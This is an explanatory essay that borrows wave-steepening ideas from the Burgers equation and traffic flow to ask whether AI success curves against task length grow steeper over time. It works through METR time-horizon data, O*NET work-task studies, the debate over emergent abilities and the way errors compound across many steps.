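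Bressan (2023), in *One Dimensional Hyperbolic Conservation Laws*, tests whether a jump will stay a single jump by splitting it in two at an intermediate height and comparing the speeds of the parts. Under the Burgers equation, a drop from 1 to 0 splits into a drop from 1 to 0.5, which moves at 0.75, and a drop from 0.5 to 0, which moves at 0.25. The one behind is faster, so they merge again. For a rise from 0 to 1, the part behind moves at 0.25 and the part ahead at 0.75, so they separate.

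The same test applies to a success curve. Suppose, as before, that four doublings of task length separate its 80% and 20% points, but now the 20% point advances one doubling every three months and the 80% point advances one every six months. After a year, the gap grows to six doublings. AI would then succeed occasionally at very long tasks well before it became reliable at them, and workers would get more warning of automation.

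### Traffic jams

The higher part of a wave doesn't have to be the faster part. Lighthill and Whitham (1955), in *On kinematic waves*, applied wave theory to long, crowded roads, where the height of the wave is the density of traffic k, in vehicles per mile or kilometre. They assumed that the flow q, the number of vehicles passing per hour, depends only on the density. Because vehicles don't appear or vanish between junctions, a small change in density then travels at the speed

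$$c = \frac{dq}{dk}$$

Vehicles themselves travel at q/k, which is faster than c on a crowded road. Suppose that they do 60 kilometres per hour when the road is nearly empty and that their speed falls in a straight line to zero at 150 vehicles per kilometre:

| Vehicles per kilometre | Vehicle speed (km/h) | Flow (vehicles per hour) | Wave speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 48 | 1,440 | 36 |
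| 60 | 36 | 2,160 | 12 |
| 75 | 30 | 2,250 | 0 |
| 120 | 12 | 1,440 | −36 |

Waves move more slowly in denser traffic, and in very dense traffic they move backward along the road. A road might have 30 vehicles per kilometre except for one stretch with 60. At the rear of that stretch, waves moving at 36 kilometres per hour catch up with waves moving at 12 and form a shock that moves at 24. Drivers reach the shock at 48 kilometres per hour and have to brake suddenly. At the front of the stretch, the faster waves are already ahead, so the density falls gradually and drivers speed up gradually as they leave.

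This jam also weakens with time as the shock absorbs the slower waves. Lighthill and Whitham estimated that after a 15-minute surge at these densities, the wave speeds on the two sides of the shock would take about six hours to come within 6 kilometres per hour of each other, and many roads are far too short for that to happen.

Steepening also occurs in traffic, which is not a fluid, but it requires a measured relation between flow and density that holds for the whole stretch of road. Lighthill and Whitham drew theirs from data for London's Great West Road and cautioned that such a relation can change with the time of day and the share of commercial vehicles. At the time, their predictions matched everyday experience, but no one had yet tested them against measurements.

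A shock can also form because the road changes. If 2,160 vehicles per hour approach a narrow section that can carry only 1,440, a queue with 120 vehicles per kilometre builds up, and its tail moves backward at 12 kilometres per hour. This happens even if the approaching traffic is perfectly uniform. A sudden slowdown at one place therefore does not prove that a gradual change in traffic density steepened on its way there.

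### Several quantities, several speeds

Describing a gas takes three numbers at each point: its pressure, density and velocity. Small disturbances therefore travel in three *families*. Two are sound waves, one moving forward through the gas and the other backward. The third consists of differences in density without differences in pressure, which drift along with the gas. The profile as a whole has no single wave speed.

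In general, the state of such a system is a list of quantities **u**. Family *i* has a speed λᵢ(**u**) and a direction **r**ᵢ(**u**), which gives the proportions in which the quantities change across a weak wave of that family. The mathematician Peter Lax distinguished between families according to whether their speed changes within the wave:

$$\nabla\lambda_i \cdot \mathbf r_i \neq 0 \quad\text{(genuinely nonlinear)}, \qquad \nabla\lambda_i \cdot \mathbf r_i = 0 \quad\text{(linearly degenerate)}$$

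The expression on the left is the rate at which the speed changes through the wave. In a *genuinely nonlinear* family it is never zero, so the speed always rises or always falls. Such a wave steepens where its faster parts are behind the slower ones and spreads out where they are ahead. Sound waves in an ideal gas are an example.

In a *linearly degenerate* family, every part of the wave has the same speed. *The Aw-Rascle-Zhang model with constraints* (2016) proves that a jump in such a family, called a *contact discontinuity*, travels at that speed. An example is an abrupt boundary between warm and cool air at the same pressure and velocity. Steepening did not make the boundary abrupt, and a gradual boundary would stay gradual.

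A single event can produce a shock, an expansion wave and a contact discontinuity. Suppose a thin wall divides a tube of still air, and the air on one side has a tenth of the pressure and an eighth of the density of the air on the other. When the wall bursts, a shock runs into the thinner air and triples its pressure, while an expansion wave runs back into the denser air. A contact discontinuity moves between them. Density drops by 38% across it but pressure doesn't change, so a pressure gauge would miss it. If AI capability also takes several numbers to describe, a sudden rise on one test could be a poor guide to the others.

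Genuine nonlinearity can fail even with only one quantity. *Nonlinear Acoustics* describes simulated shear waves, which shake a material sideways. Their crests and troughs both travel more slowly than the middle of the wave, and they form two shocks per wavelength instead of one. Likewise, if the 50% point of a success curve moved fastest, the curve would steepen below 50% and flatten above it.

### Five conditions for AI

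A success curve could get steeper for many reasons. To predict when it would become vertical from its present shape, as physicists do for a sound wave, a forecaster would need all five of these conditions to hold:

1. One quantity describes the curve at each point. For AI this is the success rate, and two generations of models with the same success curve should go on to improve in the same way.
2. The curve moves along a position axis. Human task length can serve as the axis only if longer tasks remain harder for AI from one generation to the next.
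3. The local height alone sets the speed. The 80% point must keep the same speed whatever the year, the length of task it has reached or the shape of the curve around it.
4. Faster parts are behind slower ones. On a success curve, the 80% point must gain on the 20% point.
5. Smoothing is weak. Whatever flattens the curve must act more slowly than the differences in speed that steepen it.

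## Whether AI success curves get steeper as they advance

The fourth condition is the easiest to check because it needs only two numbers for each model: the length of task it completes half the time, and the shorter length it completes 80% of the time. The curve is getting steeper if the 80% length doubles in fewer months than the 50% length.

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, publishes both numbers and calls them the 50% and 80% *time horizons*. It proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express what AI can do in terms of human abilities. A horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take a skilled human two hours. When an AI completes such a task, it is usually several times faster.

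### A test with two horizons

METR assumes that each model's success curve has a particular S-shape, called the logistic curve. For a task that takes humans a time t, the probability of success is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of its curve. The formula is easier to read in terms of the odds of success, p/(1 − p), which equal (h/t)^β. A task of length h has even odds, and each doubling of the length divides the odds by 2^β. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is

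$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/\beta}$$

On the logarithmic axis, the 80% point is 2/β doublings of task length below the 50% point, and the 20% point is the same distance above it. The gap between the 80% and 50% horizons therefore determines β, and the curve gets steeper as that gap shrinks.

Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, a gap of three doublings. If the best models' 80% horizon then doubles every three months and their 50% horizon every four, the gap shrinks by a twelfth of a doubling each month and closes after 36 months.

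| Month | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Gap in doublings | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 8 hours | 3 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 16 hours | 64 hours | 2 | 1 |
| 24 | 256 hours | 512 hours | 1 | 2 |
| 33 | 2,048 hours | 2,435 hours | 0.25 | 8 |
| 36 | 4,096 hours | 4,096 hours | 0 | infinite |

If both horizons doubled every four months instead, the gap would stay at three doublings and β at 0.67, however long the tasks became.

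Like the reciprocal of the slope in the Burgers equation, the gap shrinks at a constant rate, while β grows mostly near the end. A curve that stays logistic becomes vertical at every level at once, whereas the sine wave broke at one point first. In month 36, AI would complete every task shorter than 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work, and fail at every longer one.

A steepening curve can't stay exactly logistic, though, unless AI gets worse at some tasks. In this example, each fourfold cut in the odds makes a level move a twelfth of a doubling per month more slowly. The level with odds of 1 to 64 doesn't move, and lower levels move back towards shorter tasks. New models would then be even less likely to complete tasks that old ones almost never completed. If AI doesn't get worse at those tasks, the logistic formula could describe only the middle of a steepening curve.

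### A steep curve that never steepens

Someone whose job consists of one kind of task cares less about the shape of the curve than about how quickly it passes that task. For the success rate on the task to rise from 20% to 80%, the curve has to advance by 4/β doublings, which takes

$$\text{transition time} = \frac{4}{\beta} \times \text{doubling time}$$

With a β of 0.8 and a doubling time of four months, the transition takes 20 months. With a β of 4 and the same doubling time, the worker sees AI go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding in four months. But β stays constant in each case, so neither curve steepens. A shorter doubling time also speeds up the transition without changing the curve's shape.

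The change can be even more abrupt for a single task, because a success curve averages over many tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which at the time had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

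Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. When one system attempted one task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent and had succeeded at the rates the standard curves predict, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases.

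A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks thus means mainly that AI can do about half of them, and only partly that it is unreliable on each one. AI can go from always failing a task to always completing it within one or two releases, while the average success rate for tasks of that length rises slowly. Workers may therefore notice a sudden jump on a particular task that doesn't appear in the average curve, which is the curve forecasters have to use to check for steepening.

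### What METR's horizons show

METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. They range in length from about a second to 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks under time pressure and uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as each task's length. Where no usable human time exists, an expert estimates one. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to their successes and failures.

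METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time was 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These figures measure how fast the middle of the curve advances, but not whether the top is catching up.

METR describes the trends for the 50% and 80% horizons as "very similar" and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow them too. That is evidence against steepening, but even a small difference between the trends would matter. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every 4.3 months and is 2.5 doublings longer than the 80% horizon. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.7 months, it would catch up in about five and a half years. METR's confidence interval for the 50% doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161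 days, much wider than this difference of about 18 days. However, both horizons are estimated from the same attempts, so their errors partly cancel and the comparison between them is more precise than either trend alone.

Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons of the same model gives a more direct check. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes the 80% horizons that METR measured in 2025 for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In March 2026, METR reported that the later Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour.

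| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap in doublings | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.0 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.2 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.0 | 86 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.1 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 2.5 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 719 minutes | just over 60 minutes | about 3.4 | about 0.6 |

At face value, the success curve is getting flatter. Between o3 and GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew by 49% and the 80% horizon by only 25%. For the curve to steepen, the 80% horizon would have to grow by the larger percentage.

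However, the differences are small compared with the errors. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5's 50% horizon in the old suite runs from 68 to 281 minutes. The last row also comes from a different set of tasks. When METR switched to that set and new testing software, its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. A few tasks can also shift the result a lot. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks.

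The logistic formula also makes strong models' curves look too flat. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail at tasks that should be trivial. To give these failures a higher probability, the fitting procedure makes the whole curve shallower. METR tested this by counting all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The gap between the two horizons narrowed from about 3.4 doublings to about 2.1, roughly the same as o3's gap without the adjustment. The apparent flattening could therefore come from some failures on easy tasks.

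Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve, since they mix easier and harder tasks at each recorded length. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Its tentative correction would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, narrowing the gap between them by another 0.8 doublings. METR considers both figures very uncertain. The error is probably largest for the longest tasks, because only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. The longest tasks also determine the newest models' curves, so the flattening could hide some real steepening.

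The strongest evidence in METR's data comes from predictions. METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted curves to the rest, and predicted how each model would do on the missing family. It compared about a dozen kinds of curve, including its usual method, which gives each model its own β. The predictions were most accurate when all models shared the same β. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of accuracy, and the shared β did better on 11.

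If all models have the same β, every level of the curve advances at the same pace and the curve never steepens. But the result does not prove that β is constant, because one shared slope can predict better simply by avoiding the error that comes from estimating 26 separate slopes. A better test would compare a constant slope with one that changes steadily with release date, which would need only one extra parameter.

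The old suite also became too easy, and METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore presented new evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Success thus depends on the kind of task as well as its length, so it is harder to treat length as the only position axis.

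Some figures from inside AI companies suggest that high success rates on real work are lagging. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that OpenAI published in *Research acceleration* (2026) with an extrapolation of METR's chart based on Epoch Capabilities Index scores. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, so that estimate must be about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implies.

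This comparison uses two different sets of tasks, so it cannot show whether the gap between the 80% and 50% points is narrowing. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may be impossible. If a tenth were impossible, AI would have to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and that alone would make the 80% horizon much shorter.

### How a flattening curve can reach infinity

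Flattening might seem to rule out sudden change, but it can produce a dramatic result when AI is compared with humans. People also fail at long tasks. Suppose that their success follows a logistic curve too, with a 50% horizon h_H and a steepness β_H, and define the *human-relative horizon* H as the task length at which AI and humans have the same success rate. Setting the two curves equal gives

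$$\log_2\frac{H}{h_H} = \frac{\beta}{\beta - \beta_H}\,\log_2\frac{h}{h_H}$$

If the AI's curve is steeper than the human one, the AI does better on tasks shorter than H and worse on longer ones. As β falls towards β_H, the denominator in the formula for H approaches zero, so H goes to infinity if the AI's 50% horizon is already longer than the human one.

With invented figures for humans, say a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a steepness of 0.4, an AI whose own 50% horizon stays at 16 hours would go through these stages:

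| AI's β | Human-relative horizon | AI's success rate on a 64-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 64 hours | 30% |
| 0.5 | 256 hours | 33% |
| 0.45 | 4,096 hours | 35% |
| 0.4 | infinite | 36% |

The β values in METR's data fall from about 0.9 for o3, which METR added to its chart in April 2025, to about 0.6 for Opus 4.6, which it added in February 2026. If β kept falling at that rate, it would reach 0.4 about seven months later. The human-relative horizon would then become infinite at a definite time, as the slope of a Burgers wave does.

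The curve would be getting flatter, so this would not be wave steepening. The AI's abilities would not jump either, since its success rate on a 64-hour task rises by only six percentage points as the human-relative horizon goes from 64 hours to infinity. The horizon can become infinite because it is the point where two nearly parallel lines cross, and a small change in either line's slope moves that point a long way. An infinite horizon would still matter, because AI would then do better than people on tasks of every length, but its lead on the longest tasks would at first be tiny.

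The forecast also depends on β really falling. The evidence that it does comes from a few models on two task suites, and failures on easy tasks may explain much of the apparent fall. If all models share one β, as the best predictions suggest, the fraction in the formula is constant and the human-relative horizon never becomes infinite. With a β of 0.6, it would double three times each time the AI's own 50% horizon doubled, which would be very fast but still exponential growth.

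METR's data also give a poor estimate of the human curve. METR calculates task lengths from successful human attempts and leaves out the failed ones, so the data understate how hard people find some tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the human 50% horizon could reverse the forecast. If the AI's horizon were still shorter than the human one when the slopes became equal, the human-relative horizon would fall to zero, and AI would do worse than people at every task length.

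### Ordinary work tasks

Mertens and colleagues tested many more kinds of work. They began with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and kept the tasks where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They studied 6,648 of the remaining tasks, using 12,078 examples. Five of 41 language models attempted each example, and workers with relevant experience gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or higher counted as success, meaning that a manager would accept the result without edits.

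Success rates fell only slightly with task length. A tenfold increase in length reduced the logarithm of the odds of success by 0.27, enough to lower an average success rate of 60% by 6.6 percentage points. For METR's tasks, Mertens and colleagues estimated a reduction of 1.08, four times as much.

These slopes are not values of β, because Mertens and colleagues used logarithms to base 10, while METR's formula uses natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 10, or about 2.303, converts them:

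| Data | Change in log-odds for a tenfold longer task | β | Doublings from 80% to 20% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | −1.08 | 0.47 | 8.5 |
| Work tasks, all models | −0.27 | 0.12 | 34 |
| Work tasks, smaller models | −0.23 | 0.10 | 40 |
| Work tasks, larger models | −0.32 | 0.14 | 29 |
| Work tasks, frontier models of 2023–2024 | −0.27 | 0.12 | 34 |
| Work tasks, frontier models of 2025 | −0.28 | 0.12 | 33 |

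The β for METR's data is lower here than for the single models above, probably because this estimate pools models with different horizons, which flattens the curve.

Mertens and colleagues call a steep success curve a "crashing wave" and a flat one a "rising tide". A curve counts as a crashing wave if it is steep enough that AI goes quickly from failing each task to passing it, even if the curve isn't getting steeper. METR's curve fits that description much better than theirs does.

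Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for the difference. METR's suite includes tasks that take a few seconds, while theirs doesn't, but leaving out the shortest tasks only changes METR's slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length would flatten the curve, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. Fitting each model separately doesn't produce systematically steeper curves either. They think the difference more likely comes from the kind of work. METR's tasks have fixed right answers, while much office work can be acceptable in many forms.

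The survey may also have left out some of what makes long tasks hard. Each example had to contain all the information needed to complete it, and the models could not open files, ask colleagues or work through several rounds of feedback. A project that takes a person 20 hours may include many hours spent finding information that the researchers had already given the model.

The slope varies even within ordinary work. It is −0.34 for architecture and engineering and −0.14 for office support. In about half of the occupational groups, including legal work, it is indistinguishable from zero. If task length has no effect on success, the curve has no front to steepen and a time horizon isn't meaningful.

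A very flat curve also makes the horizon a misleading measure of speed. Mertens and colleagues found that the task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's data. But a task would still need about 34 doublings to go from 20% to 80% success, which would take more than seven and a half years at that pace. In METR's data, GPT-5's β and a doubling time of 4.3 months imply 21 months for the same rise. When the curve is nearly flat, a small rise in the success rate greatly lengthens the horizon, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate. It rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year for tasks between five minutes and 24 hours long.

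The comparison between older and newer frontier models is the most informative one for steepening. Their slopes are almost the same, −0.27 and −0.28, so the newer models gained about equally in log-odds on short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues also fitted a curve whose slope could change steadily with release date, and found no statistically significant change. This is a more direct test of steepening than comparing shared and separate slopes. But it covers only 15 months of frontier releases, from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, so it could have missed a slow change.

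Models with more than 100 billion parameters have steeper success curves than smaller models, with a slope of −0.32 compared with −0.23, and the difference remains after adjusting for release date. Their advantage is greatest on short tasks. If developers had improved AI only by making models bigger, the curves would probably have steepened. But newer models gained as much on long tasks as on short ones. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may need extra training in how to combine smaller steps.

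This counts against the third condition, that height alone sets the speed. The speed of the 80% point seems to depend on whether developers build larger models or train them differently, so two models with the same success curve could later improve differently. A change in development methods could also start or stop steepening in a way that no one could predict from the shape of the curve.

### How the difficulty axis changes the slope

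On a logarithmic axis, every doubling of task length covers the same distance. If an 80% horizon of one hour and a 50% horizon of eight hours both double, the gap between them stays at three doublings but grows from 7 hours to 14. The curve therefore keeps its shape on a logarithmic axis but flattens on a linear one.

Neither axis necessarily matches how hard the tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated that difficulty from the results, counting a task as harder if fewer systems complete it. They then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve is close to a straight line on the logarithmic axis, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

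Nguyen and Fithian's curves, which allow for the flat stretch, predicted held-out results better than METR's straight-line assumption did on all 12 measures. The 50% horizons changed most for systems that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates lie outside METR's original confidence intervals.

An uneven axis can make a curve seem to steepen even when AI improves at a steady rate. Suppose each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except the four doublings from 2 to 32 minutes, which add only one unit in total. AI gains one unit every four months, and the 50% and 80% points are always three units apart.

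| Month | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 seconds | 2 minutes | 3 |
| 4 | 30 seconds | 32 minutes | 6 |
| 8 | 1 minute | 64 minutes | 6 |
| 12 | 2 minutes | 128 minutes | 6 |
| 16 | 32 minutes | 256 minutes | 3 |
| 20 | 64 minutes | 512 minutes | 3 |

The 50% horizon jumps across the flat stretch first, which flattens the curve. The 80% horizon jumps across it a year later. Someone who measured the horizons only in months 12 and 16 would see the gap between them halve and expect them to meet in month 20, but the gap stays at three doublings.

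The third condition fails in this example because a level's speed depends on which tasks it has reached, much as cars slow down where a road narrows.

A forecaster can check for steepening without relying on a particular axis by comparing two generations of AI on the same tasks. Stretching the axis moves a two-hour task to a different position but doesn't change how often either generation completes it. If the newer generation gains more log-odds on short tasks than on long ones, its curve is steeper than the older one's at each task length, whatever the axis. If it gains equally on all tasks, a smooth curve cannot become vertical on any smooth axis. Mertens and colleagues found that newer models' gains over older ones were roughly equal on short and long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's improved curves predict METR's results better than the straight-line version, but both versions assume equal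 gains.

Errors in METR's task times could also distort the axis. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though systematic timing errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor moves the whole curve sideways without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, which compresses the long end of the axis and makes curves look steeper there.

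The axis is even less certain for tasks longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time should continue there. Horizons could jump while AI improves at its usual pace if the relation flattens again, or stall if it steepens.

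## How steady improvement produces abrupt test scores

The vertical axis of a capability chart can mislead as much as the difficulty axis, because a test score doesn't measure ability directly. Testers calculate it from a model's answers by a fixed rule, and many rules give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the simplest case. An underlying ability z grows steadily with the logarithm of the model's scale s,

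$$z = a\log s + b$$

and the model passes only if z is above a threshold τ. The score goes from 0 to 1 at the scale where z crosses τ, although z grows at the same rate before and after. The scoring rule alone produces the jump, without a moving profile or any differences in speed.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test over several tenfold increases in training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or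 training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times the compute and no major change of design.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring was partly responsible for the jumps. A test that requires an exact answer can hide gradual progress, and on six of the tasks the small models' loss was improving while their scores stayed near chance. But some jumps appeared on multiple-choice tests, where no long answer has to be exactly right, so they considered this explanation incomplete.

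Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a theory. If a model's loss on each token of the answer is ℓ, it gives the right token a probability of p = e^(−ℓ). If errors are independent, the chance of getting all L tokens right is

$$\text{score} = p^L = e^{-L\ell}$$

A smooth fall in ℓ can therefore produce a sharp rise in the score. This happened in tests of GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Performance on the longer answers jumped under exact scoring, but improved smoothly when measured by the number of wrong tokens in the same answers.

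"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that small models appeared to score zero because the tests were too short to catch their rare correct answers. A model that gets each of five digits right 30% of the time produces a perfect answer about once in 400 attempts, so a test with 100 questions will usually record no successes. With more questions, every GPT-3 model scored above chance.

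More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench scores used those rules. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the effect of scoring more directly by rescoring multiple-choice tasks on which the scores of Google's LaMDA models had jumped. The jumps disappeared when they used the *Brier score*, the squared error of the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers. They also created new jumps by changing how they scored some small image-reconstruction networks. The networks' error fell smoothly as they grew, but they seemed to gain an ability suddenly when only images below a fixed error counted as successes.

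Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some reported jumps came from the analysis, but they did not rule out real ones. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still calls the suddenness of emergent abilities contested.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the main reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mix of text and plotted scores on 12 tests against loss instead of size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

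On the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting right answers. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but this is not necessarily a sign of learning. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing and gives each option 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75. A model that starts out confidently wrong can improve to about 0.75 just by becoming less confident.

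Once above chance, though, the scores in this study rose gradually rather than leaping from failure to success. A forecaster who extended the flat part of the curve would still have missed the bend at a loss of 2.2. That value isn't universal, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

Some thresholds come from the structure of the network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the usual design for language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric would not give a network with fewer layers this ability.

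Multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30%. It chooses that option if the most likely wrong one has 29%, but not if the wrong one has 31%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) concluded that forecasters must also predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with scale.

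This matters because forecasters often assume that a fixed function connects ability to score. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits a separate S-shaped curve to each test to convert loss on that test into accuracy, following a method Meta used for Llama 3. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that forecasters who use general loss instead assume that average loss contains everything needed to predict a score and that the relation between the two is logistic.

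Neither assumption is safe. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. Of the other 28, some showed sudden breakthroughs, while others were noisy, showed no trend, or got worse with scale. The pattern could also change with the experimental set-up. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other details. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that curves fitted directly to compute predicted larger models' scores better than a two-step method that predicted loss from compute and then scores from loss.

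So a scoring rule can create a jump, but smooth loss doesn't guarantee that a smooth ability lies behind every score.

### Compounding over many steps

All-or-nothing scoring has its largest effect on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and each step has the same independent chance p of success. The chance of completing the task is p²⁰. The number of steps that a model can complete half the time follows from setting pⁿ equal to 0.5:

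$$H_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 20-step task | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times as long, though the gain looks tiny on a chart of accuracy. The error rate also falls tenfold, so charting it on a logarithmic axis would show the same improvement without a jump. If developers halve the error rate every four months, the horizon doubles every four months.

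The formula also limits how abrupt the score can be. For success on the 20-step task to rise from 10% to 90%, the error rate per step has to fall from about 10.9% to 0.5%. More precisely, −ln p has to fall by a factor of 22, whatever the task's length. If −ln p falls as a power of compute, a longer task moves the rise to larger models but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic compute axis. Under Microsoft AI's scaling law, a 22-fold fall in the loss above the floor would take tens of millions of times as much compute. The scoring rule can amplify a rapid improvement, but a jump within one or two tenfold steps of compute also requires errors on the particular task to fall much faster than average loss.

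In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the horizon formula to argue that shrinking gains on short tests can hide rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. To test the formula's assumptions, they gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total, which took no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one in this test, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% success on the whole task within 15 turns.

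The model would have lasted much longer if its accuracy per turn had stayed near 100%. Accuracy fell partly because the text the model had to read kept growing, and partly because of what Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*, in which a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. They demonstrated this by planting errors in the record of earlier turns. Very large models coped well with long error-free records but still did worse after planted errors, while models trained to reason before answering did no worse after them.

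Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions the leading models of 2025 could do in a single turn with 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If every step were equally reliable, the models would be 99.99% and 99.95% accurate per step. A test of single steps would need thousands of questions to tell the two models apart.

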